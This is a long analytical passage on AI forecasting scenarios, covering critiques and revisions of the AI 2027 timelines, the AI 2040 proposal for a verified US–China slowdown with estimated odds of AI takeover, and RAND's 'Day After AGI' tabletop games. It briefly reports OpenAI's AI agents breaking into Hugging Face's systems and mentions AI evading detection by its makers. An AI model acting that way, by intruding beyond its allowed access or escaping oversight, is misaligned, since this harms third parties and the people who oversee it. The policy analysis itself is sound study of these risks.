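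Each doubling on this curve takes 10% less time than the last (4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6), so even an endless series of them takes only 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start and however long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Another reader ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

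The AI Futures Project had already answered the reader who joked that the model would get from a sloth with an abacus to AGI within a few years. It admitted that it had programmed the trend in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but still thought the trend might describe systems like today's, for which the speed-up seemed real. This is a reasonable defence of the curve as a short-term approximation, but it does not show that the approximation is good.

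The physicist then questioned the evidence for the curve. METR's data had only 11 points. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted them about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The model's treatment of research speeds, when run backwards, also implied that AI progress in 2025 was more than 50 percent faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up improvements in algorithms, one part of that progress, by only 3 to 30 percent.

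The forecasters preferred their second method, which started from RE-Bench, a test of AI engineering skill. They fitted a curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans on the test, then added time for the gaps between test performance and real work. The physicist found that the simulation used each forecaster's own range of dates instead of the fitted curve. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those ranges, but the ranges differed a good deal from the curve's result.

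A widely shared graph of the "AI 2027 prediction" did not come from the model. Lifland plotted real simulation runs beside it and agreed that the graph was not representative.

The AI 2027 team paid the physicist a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. Lifland dropped one argument that actually supported the opposite conclusion, and a revised version of the model let the 10 percent figure vary. He and Kokotajlo did not accept that the errors overturned their main claim, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland at first expected no significant change in his median forecast, but in July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The team replaced the whole model that December.

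This damages the story less than it might seem to. The team wrote the story and the model side by side, but spent perhaps a twentieth as much effort on the model. Kokotajlo chose 2027 before the final model existed and used the model mostly as a check. But many readers believed that sophisticated modelling had produced the story, so they took the year more seriously. The team could have prevented this misunderstanding by stating at the top of the model that it was a rough check.

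The physicist recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty", which is close to what RAND advises. Defenders of the model answered that officials cannot choose such plans without some idea of how likely each future is. An official deciding how much to spend this year needs rough odds, and no better model was available. But the official should still treat the odds as approximate, and a curve that reaches infinity at a specific date made them look more reliable than they were.

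### How the forecasts moved

The team's forecasts cover several milestones that news reports often run together. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is a slightly lower bar than the "superhuman coder" milestone the team used in 2025. The team now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than many other forecasters use. The final milestone is superintelligence. Dates in the table are medians unless marked otherwise.

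| Date of forecast | Automated coder | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland: 2030 (superhuman coder) | Kokotajlo: 2028; Lifland: 2031 | In the story: around the end of 2027 |
| July and August 2025 | – | Kokotajlo: end of 2029; Lifland: 2033 | – |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | Kokotajlo: December 2030; Lifland: January 2035 | In press reports: 2034 |
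| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | Kokotajlo: about mid-2029; Lifland: about mid-2033 | – |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier overall | Slightly earlier overall | – |
| October 2026 | – | – | Kokotajlo: about 50 percent by 2029 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why they moved back towards earlier dates that April. After METR published new measurements, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change rests on his judgment of what an automated coder requires, and someone less impressed by the same model would have kept a later date.

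By August the team wanted a method that relied less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers there worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to about 20 times unaided speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

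The result depends heavily on the starting speed, which nobody knows well. A speed of 1.04, the lowest figure from a METR study, gives the spring of 2030, while a speed of about 4, the estimate from a survey of Anthropic's employees, gives September 2027. Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods of forecasting the automated coder gave nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

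The August update also changed what the forecasts mean. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the team had never made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. From then on, the dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. This suits a government deciding whether to slow AI down that wants to know what will happen if it doesn't. A forecast that includes the chance of a slowdown would be more useful to a small country that cannot influence the leading companies.

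The forecasts seem to have kept changing. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, gives Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2029 as 50 percent. The AI Futures Project revised its dates again after a later METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the change but thought it went too far. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, "contra" the project, which implies that the project's estimate was at least 50 percent. A year after many people had dismissed the 2027 date, the project considered something close to the original scenario a real possibility.

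### The postponed apocalypse

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. The *Guardian* wrote that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The magazine *Inc* wrote that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline.

Kokotajlo had not predicted human extinction by 2027. Extinction occurs in only one of the story's two endings, and years after 2027. The AI Futures Project complained that the reports also compared the old modal year with new figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years, and Lifland's had moved by about three and a half. A reader who compared the 2027 in the title with the 2034 in the press would have thought the forecast had slipped by seven years.

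The press took 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, for example, did so in a report based on the *Guardian*'s story. The date probably came from a single run of the team's new model with Lifland's settings, which the website displayed by default. It was not anyone's overall forecast, and Lifland's own median for AGI, an earlier milestone, was January 2035.

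The journalists were careless, but the team had made the mistake easy to make. The team admitted it had not published its new modal year or its old medians very prominently, and it changed the website's default afterwards. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast about a year and a half earlier, which reversed more than half of the postponement.

### Grading the story against events

AI 2027 is detailed enough for its writers to check it against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares each measurable prediction for 2025 with what happened and expresses the result as a speed. A score of 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April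 and $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of the scenario's two, so the score on this item would be about a third.

Events moved at 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace when averaged over categories of prediction, depending on the type of average, and the team settled on about 65 percent. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this method was a worse guide, although it would have made their scenario look more accurate.

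In the scenario, AI takes over coding at roughly the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent about 33 months after publication. Dividing both periods by the score of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. The two men moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

| Prediction | What happened |
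|---|---|
| 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| About $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company by late 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| AI agents that impress in demonstrations but often fail in practice | Broadly correct |
| Widespread automation of coding in early 2026 | Broadly correct |
| China merges its AI projects and puts computing power first in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
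| OpenBrain protects itself against insiders and criminal hackers | Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure even against current AI agents |

The revenue result weakens one of Inference Magazine's objections, that the scenario relied on unrealistic sales, though the largest sales in the scenario come later. The failed predictions about China and security matter more to a government than the coding score. They concern politics and institutions, where there was no trend line to extrapolate, and the scenario's arms race depends on them.

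By July 2026 the team's preliminary estimate had risen to about 75 percent, and in August it gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Some of this rise may come from the team's decision in August to drop its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included the coding test, one of the slowest items. The team considers its prediction about public concern over AI its biggest error, and suspects that it chose the wrong survey to measure that concern.

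These grades come from the people who made the predictions, and no outsider appears to have graded the whole story. In a separate survey about AI in 2025, other forecasters also expected too much progress on the coding test, predicting 88 percent by the end of the year when the actual score was 81. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Kokotajlo's team missed by more on the coding test (10.5 points against 7) but came much closer on revenue. An outside verdict should arrive in 2028, because the researcher Jan Kulveit has bet the team that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The possible judges include Philip Tetlock, who found that experts overrated the futures they had imagined.

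A score of 65 or 75 percent is good, given that AI 2027 called its own task impossible, but it doesn't show that the rest of the scenario will come true at a slower pace. The measured period covers gradual improvements in products that companies were already selling. It includes none of the 25-fold or 250-fold research speedups that produce superintelligence in the scenario.

### What reached Washington

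Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website, and team members had spoken at Harvard and OpenAI. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests, apparently Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The *Guardian* later wrote only that Vance had seemed to refer to *AI 2027* while discussing the arms race.

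If Vance did read it, he came away stressing the danger of falling behind China. In the story, that fear is what leads the committee to the ending in which everyone dies. A leader can read a scenario closely and still draw a conclusion its writers would dislike. (Some critics go further and accuse such stories of encouraging a race.)

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made the largest claim about the influence of AI 2027. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo wrote that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, Marcus published *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that the United States had built its entire national policy around an idea with no sound analysis behind it. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. He also thought the White House was guided by podcasts that had promoted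 the scenario and had refused to air his rebuttal.

Krishnan's reaction is good evidence that the story had reached the White House, and some evidence that it changed minds there, since people are seldom angry about being misled by something they ignored. But Marcus doesn't name any law, order or budget that would have been different without it. The main elements of the policy he criticises also predate *AI 2027*. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Before *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and they had more money and better access to ministers than its five authors.

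Linking a government decision to AI 2027 would take a memo, a speech or a participant's account showing that officials changed course after reading it. Such a record may exist, since governments often keep these papers private for years. AI 2027 has clearly drawn attention, but nobody has yet shown that it led officials to act.

### Did the year take over the debate?

Marcus had granted in an earlier essay that the story was conceivable. He objected that the future was vastly more likely to go some other way, and that the story worked as marketing for companies that wanted investors to believe AGI was close. The first point is correct for any story with so many steps, and the authors would agree. But people can use an unlikely story to find weaknesses, as Shell's managers did. Marcus's objection applies to readers who treated the story as the expected future, and his account of the White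 House suggests that some did.

Marcus then made his own confident forecast that AGI would not come in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't come this decade. Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty", which means roughly even odds of AGI this decade. By April 2026 his median was back inside the decade. Marcus may still be right about 2029, but he misread Kokotajlo's median as a prediction against AGI this decade, much as others had misread a modal year as a firm arrival date.

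Much of the public debate was about the year. The January headlines were about little else, and the AI Futures Project found that most of the bets people offered it depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028. Lifland was surprised that so much careful criticism dealt with the timeline model instead of the story. In the first weeks, specialists also argued about China, tariffs, public anger, computing power and whether the AI in the story would let its makers catch it. The year seems to have dominated discussion most among journalists, politicians and people who wanted to bet.

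Whether the title caused the focus on dates is less clear. People asked when AGI would arrive long before 2025, and a date makes an easier headline than an argument about experiments and chips. The title surely increased that focus, since it put the modal year on the cover while the medians were in a footnote. A different title would have changed the headlines, but perhaps not the number of articles about dates.

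Nobody has measured whether the title anchored readers' estimates. Estimates of AGI's arrival were already getting earlier before AI 2027 appeared. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the estimate moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and prediction markets moved in the same direction. Marcus read an early draft and didn't change his view, but his case proves little because a committed sceptic would probably be less likely to anchor than a busy official with no prior view.

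Kokotajlo and colleagues defend concreteness by arguing that painting the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that definite predictions let everyone see years later who was right. Definite predictions have already helped in this way. A physicist could find errors because the team had published its numbers and code, and the team could learn from its wrong predictions about China and security because it had made them specific. Nobody could have made these corrections if the team had written only that AI might transform society fairly soon.

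The first reason has less support, since only the writers can report what they noticed while writing, and people who write scenarios usually enjoy it. The AI 2027 team did persuade others to write their own. One reader soon wrote an alternative in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and protests delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. An official who read both scenarios would have had something closer to Shell's pair of contrasting stories.

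A vaguer document would probably have found far fewer readers. *AI 2027* had a plot, a skilled popular writer and interviews on well-known podcasts, and few people outside the field read long reports about probability distributions. But a scenario can be concrete without a single year in its title. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also had a year in its title and seems to have reached a much smaller audience, so the date alone was not enough to attract readers. The team could have kept the months inside the story, printed its median forecasts beside the title and added a page on how events would differ if everything took twice as long. These changes would have taken little work and might have prevented most of the January headlines, although some readers would still have remembered only the earliest date.

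### Planning for 2027 or for 2030

Sarma and colleagues see little practical difference between AGI arriving in 2027 and in 2030. They want planners to ask how to prepare for several possible futures, including ones that leave very little time, instead of asking when AGI will arrive.

The history of these forecasts partly supports them. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later and then a year and a half earlier, within twelve months of publication. A ministry that rewrote its plans after each update would have delayed its preparations in January 2026 and rushed them in April. In January, his forecast and Lifland's were also about four years apart, although the two share data and a model. That gap was larger than the widely reported change in either man's forecast, so an official who waited for the experts to agree on a year might not start preparing until after AGI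 had arrived.

The year still matters for slow preparations. A government that needs three years to train inspectors has to start now to be ready by Kokotajlo's date of mid-2029, while Lifland's date of mid-2033 would leave time for a pilot first. A law that lets ministers demand information from AI companies takes less time and would be useful on either date. The government could pass the law now, start training a small group of inspectors, and decide later how many more to hire.

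Zvi gives much the same advice, though he is more alarmed. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility and that any plan that presumes more time is bad. He thinks a plan is equally bad if it expects the crucial events in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

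## AI 2040: a scenario written as a recommendation

*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario about what governments should do, published on 9 July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the team that wrote *AI 2027*. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed in the announcement blog post that this is what they think should happen, not what they think will happen. The year in the title is therefore a target, and missing it would not make the document a failed forecast. It could still fail as a plan if no government can use it, or if using it makes things worse.

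### Counting chips instead of trusting rivals

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American election. The next year, the president proposes that the United States and China stop racing to superintelligence, and China agrees. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and parts of the new scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China's leaders share American fears about losing control of AI, and that an enforced tie would suit them because they are behind.

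Neither government trusts the other, so their inspectors count chips. Training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few factories make them, and the data centres that house them are too large and use too much power to hide easily. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed guide from a Japanese consultancy, sets out the steps. In 2029 the big data-centre owners and their suppliers declare their purchases and sales, starting with companies that bought more than about $100 million worth of chips. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, though existing models keep running. Within a year the count covers any company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, equal to about 2,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each government is then confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

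Those figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100s, so 1 percent would be 2.8 million, enough for a serious secret project. The team allows for this and, according to Alexander, estimates that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

Training resumes in 2030 under common rules. Companies must publish almost all their AI research so that rivals and auditors can see how each leading model was trained and dozens of companies can catch up. What customers do with the models stays private. The team also wants companies to give the public access to advanced models they now use only for internal testing, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report based on the Washington Post. Kokotajlo expected the companies to dislike this. Regulators steer progress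 towards larger data centres and away from better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot take back a published algorithm.

In AI 2040, America and China raise a shared limit on AI capability until 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field. They then pause for about five years and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. To discourage cheating, each country builds its new data centres within the other's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the Americans would try to seize the Chinese chips, but China would destroy them first. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War doctrine.

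### Recommending a future instead of predicting one

In *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt the plan and predicts what will happen if they do. Grübler and Nakićenović wanted this kind of conditional forecast for climate policy.

Nobody can check a conditional forecast if the condition is never met. The scenario has the economy growing by about 50 percent in 2032. If the United States and China sign no agreement, the team will never learn whether that figure was right. This is a disadvantage compared with *AI 2027*, whose mistakes about China and company security were visible within a year.

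The team chose a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe, step by step, a plausible world in which they succeed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, asks supporters of rival plans to test them the same way, because an abstract plan can hide contradictions. The test seems useful because the team had to work out why China would agree and what would happen to hidden chips, questions that writers can skip in a list of principles.

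However, AI 2040 tests only what its writers left open. Alexander says the story assumes a wise and far-sighted America "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they naturally would. The story therefore examines whether China would accept the offer, but not whether an American president would make it. The writers also judge whether their own steps are plausible, which is risky because imagining a future can make it seem more likely, as it did for Tetlock's experts.

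The team doesn't claim that its plan is likely. Hamamoto collects the team's estimates for the main ways the United States could respond. The second and third columns give Lifland's figures for what would follow if the government attempted each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the six authors.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
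|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan A does 47 points better than the race in the second column. A document that shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the chance of an AI takeover by about half a point, which would easily justify a year's work by six people. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident in the ranking. Even the recommended plan leaves a 28 percent chance of takeover, which explains why the blog post describes it as the least bad plan the team knows of.

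### The dates that remain

The deal that AI 2040 recommends may come too late. In the scenario, companies are on course to fully automate AI research in 2030, a year after the presidents sign the deal. When the team began writing, Larsen gave even odds of this happening by roughly that year. Kokotajlo expects it sooner. In September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that automated AI research had about a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). By his estimate, companies are as likely as not to reach the point the deal is meant to control before the presidents sign it.

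The team would answer that governments should act sooner than they do in the story. But some of the work would still take time. Alexander puts the monitoring equipment one or two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an independent report, finds that governments could probably verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install special hardware in the data centres and build a jointly checked facility that can analyse secret data without revealing it. A government that paid for this equipment in 2026 could use it whether automation came in 2028 or 2033. If it waited for the crisis, it would have to rely on inspectors and a halt to training, the crude measures used in the scenario's first year.

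The end date has a different basis. Alexander gives several reasons not to delay much longer than a decade. Treaties break down. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A secret project gets further every year. Chips also get cheaper, by about 30 percent a year according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. At that rate, the $100 million purchase that triggers a declaration in 2029 would cost about $3 million ten years later, and inspectors would have far more buyers to watch.

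All these limits run from the day of the agreement, so a deal signed in 2032 would put the end date in the early 2040s. The plan can still work if its 2030 date is off by several years, provided that date is too early rather than too late.

### Is it possible, and would it be good?

Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Kokotajlo replied that he was aiming for careful analysis and hoped more politically skilled people would turn it into something compelling, which is candid but leaves the hardest part to others.

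Csaba Tóth, a reader who commented on the announcement, pointed out that the scenario depends on American leaders seeing AI and China as one problem by 2028, while most politicians treat them as separate. He also asked why a government facing voters who dislike AI companies wouldn't take the companies over, which is easier to explain in a campaign than mutual inspections. The team's Plan B comes close to this by merging the major American laboratories into one project under the president. Tóth's objection still applies to Plan A, which depends on the companies staying private and the public staying patient for a decade.

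People who fear AI most may find the plan too permissive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, but would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without the risks, with no target year. In *AI 2040*, companies resume training stronger systems within about a year. If Alexander is right that treaties decay, a long halt could end in a new race with cheaper chips, but if he is wrong, Plan A takes large risks in the 2030s for little reason. Publishing all research could also help somebody discover an algorithm that needs so few chips that chip inspections would not catch it. The *AI 2040* team expects most progress to keep requiring large data centres, and much of the plan depends on that.

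Others think AI 2040 goes too far, and several critics called its chip rules Orwellian. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the rules resemble American rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register, keep records and accept inspections, and that they might raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison is fair for the first years, when the rules apply to chip factories and companies such as Google. It gets weaker as chips become cheaper, and Alexander concedes that fully stopping that trend could require measures that look authoritarian.

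In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi lists many such complaints, notes that they come in opposite pairs, and takes this as a sign that the team is doing something right. That doesn't follow, since a plan can be too intrusive for its citizens and still too weak to stop a secret project. He has a better answer for people who say the plan will never happen, which is that they should work out an alternative.

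### Having a plan before the crisis

After a shock, governments may adopt a plan that none of them would adopt today. Milton Friedman argued in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of economists like him was to keep alternatives alive until they became politically possible. Alexander cites Friedman in defense of *AI 2040* and challenges its opponents to say what they expect the government to do instead once the crisis is obvious. Kokotajlo makes a more specific version of the argument in the interview that tportal relays. He predicts that an American president will one day panic about AI, and he hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be part of the public debate.

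The political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on hundreds of interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He found that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently. When a pressing problem and a favourable mood coincide, a "policy window" opens, and people who have spent years refining a proposal can attach it to the problem. The window soon closes, so Kingdon thought a proposal had to be ready beforehand, but that this was far from enough. He found that proposals survive only if specialists think they would work and if they fit the values of the people who must approve them.

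The US Department of Homeland Security is a well-documented example. In 1999, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that Americans would probably die in attacks on their own soil in the next 25 years, possibly in large numbers. It gave no specific date. Early in 2001, it proposed a homeland security agency that would combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the federal disaster agency, FEMA. A congressman introduced a bill that March, but it did not pass. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joe Lieberman introduced a bill based on the commission's proposal. President Bush resisted creating a new department until June 2002, when he proposed a larger one. He signed the law creating it that November.

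Congress might have reorganised these agencies anyway, but the commission's design gave it a starting point, and the steps from report to bill to law are unusually easy to trace. The example also raises two concerns about *AI 2040*. First, a purely domestic reorganisation took 14 months, even with a draft available and the nation in shock, which is longer than the scenario allows between the crisis and automated AI research. Second, a plan prepared in advance can still be a poor one, and critics later blamed the merger for weakening FEMA before Hurricane Katrina.

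The argument would be weaker if many prepared plans went unused in the crises they were written for, as the American pandemic playbook apparently did in 2020, or if governments usually improvised, as Britain did with lockdown. Looking only at the policies governments adopted can't settle this, because think tanks publish so many proposals that almost any new law will resemble an earlier proposal. A fair test would list proposals written before a crisis, then check how many of them governments adopted and how closely.

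### From July to the new Congress

Within days of the scenario's publication, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development.

The clearest effect since then has been on the authors' own plans. On 5 August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) answered the letter in *How to pace the US frontier*, with proposals for American regulation that they had worked out in about a week. *AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious domestic rules, but they now suggested that it may be good to start at home, partly because slower American companies would leave Chinese ones less to copy or steal. Adapting was sensible, but the need to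 do so shows that the prepared plan didn't fit the opportunity very well. The plan centres on a treaty with China, while the July attack came from an American company's own systems.

On 30 September Kokotajlo testified at a Senate hearing about the attack. In his opening statement, he called for AI companies to be much more transparent and to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from around half to, for example, 10 percent. He didn't mention *AI 2040* or a treaty. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, asked whether developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead. At a New York City Council hearing five days later, Kokotajlo called for transparency and a slower pace (RTTNews, *AI Researchers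 Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*, 2026).

AI 2040 has gained attention and access, but no bill or official statement in these debates can yet be traced to it. People had demanded transparency, a main part of Plan A, long before the scenario appeared, so a senator could support it without having read the scenario.

The opening may last, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Schneier and Sanders (2026) complained in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* that the party still had no compelling plan for AI, a gap that somebody will fill if Friedman's argument is right. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that a strong one would struggle to get the 67 needed to override President Trump's veto. He expects more from measures that both parties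 already like, such as stopping China from stealing models and tightening chip export controls.

A modest plan may fit this window better than an ambitious one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI is worth the downsides, but they argue that it can't be done well without preparation now. They therefore recommend developing verification technology and keeping diplomatic options open. They chose measures that would have small downsides, or clear benefits, even if automated AI research never became dangerous. An official could accept their list without accepting the 2030 date or Plan A.

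### When a story changes the future it describes

Publishing a forecast can also make it more likely to come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. The chip industry gradually came to treat his forecast as a schedule, and from the 1990s it published roadmaps of what each generation of chips would require and when. Makers of lithography machines could then invest years ahead, expecting chip makers to be ready for their products, and chip makers could plan factories around machines that did not exist yet. Each company also feared falling behind rivals that kept to the schedule. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. But progress still depended on physics, and it slowed in the 2010s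 even though everyone knew the target.

A date for AGI might work in the same way if investors finance data centres to meet it and companies hurry because they think their rivals believe it. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues more broadly that AGI is a case of "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague later time. Ordinary hype fades when it fails to deliver something promised soon, but nobody can check a promise this vague, so investment continues. In this account, scenarios and technical documents help by making a technology that doesn't exist seem real and urgent. This benefits venture capitalists and technology leaders who present themselves as guardians of humanity's future and regard democratic regulation as obsolete.

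The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by AGI's promoters, so it can't show how much money any story attracted. Investors could also look at the companies' actual sales. *AI 2027* fits the theory badly because it gave dates that readers could check within months. *AI 2040* fits better in one respect, because it promises enormous wealth in the 2030s, but it recommends tighter government control of the companies than almost anyone else does.

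Gary Marcus's complaint that *AI 2027* served as marketing for AI companies is more accurate, since a firm can quote the part about imminent superintelligence and leave out the part about extinction. Governments can also read selectively, as Vice President Vance's worry about China suggested. *AI 2040* gives such readers a Plan B, and Hamamoto notes that the authors fear politicians could adopt its sabotage without its slowdown. By the authors' own odds, Plan B is at least as likely as the plan they recommend.

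Warnings can also lead to restraint. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war that destroys a city in Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. The film played at most a small part in the treaty, which also needed Mikhail Gorbachev, but Reagan's reaction shows that a frightening story can strengthen a person's wish for both weapons and peace.

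Employees of the AI companies asked for a slower pace in July, and by September Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that it was needed. Years of warnings probably contributed, although by then a real attack had made the danger much easier to believe. Kokotajlo told the senators that the companies had not yet meaningfully slowed down, and that if they did, progress towards automated AI research would slow.

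A warning that prevents what it predicts will look like a false alarm. If 2030 passes without automated AI research, some people will say the forecast was wrong and others that restraint prevented it. Records of how much computing power AI companies used for AI research, and which training runs they cancelled, would help settle the argument, but the companies would have to start publishing them well before 2030.

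## Crisis games about advanced AI

Officials who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still discuss what they would do if it caused a crisis next week. RAND built a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI" on this idea. Each exercise begins with a crisis already under way, so the organisers don't first have to persuade anyone that one is coming.

The approach is older than the current interest in AI. RAND first used it to study nuclear proliferation, then applied it to computer attacks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about a future conflict in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. RAND ran the exercise six times between January and June 1995, and the designers refined their ideas after each run.

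### Starting inside the crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version of the game. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in emergencies, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and they discuss what to recommend. A second briefing then advances the scenario, usually by making the crisis worse. In some runs, the players finish by working out what the government could have done beforehand. A game takes two hours and needs no preparation, so busy officials can attend and RAND can repeat it with different people.

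Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises rather than in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. If they are right, it is useful to find out before a crisis what officials will wish they had during one.

The method only partly removes the date. The designers set each game 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that technology and politics are much the same as today. This keeps the discussion practical, but it leaves out how much time there is to prepare. Players may say they want backup systems for the power grid, but they can't learn from the game whether to start a five-year programme or buy something that will work by next spring.

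### "Cyber Surprise"

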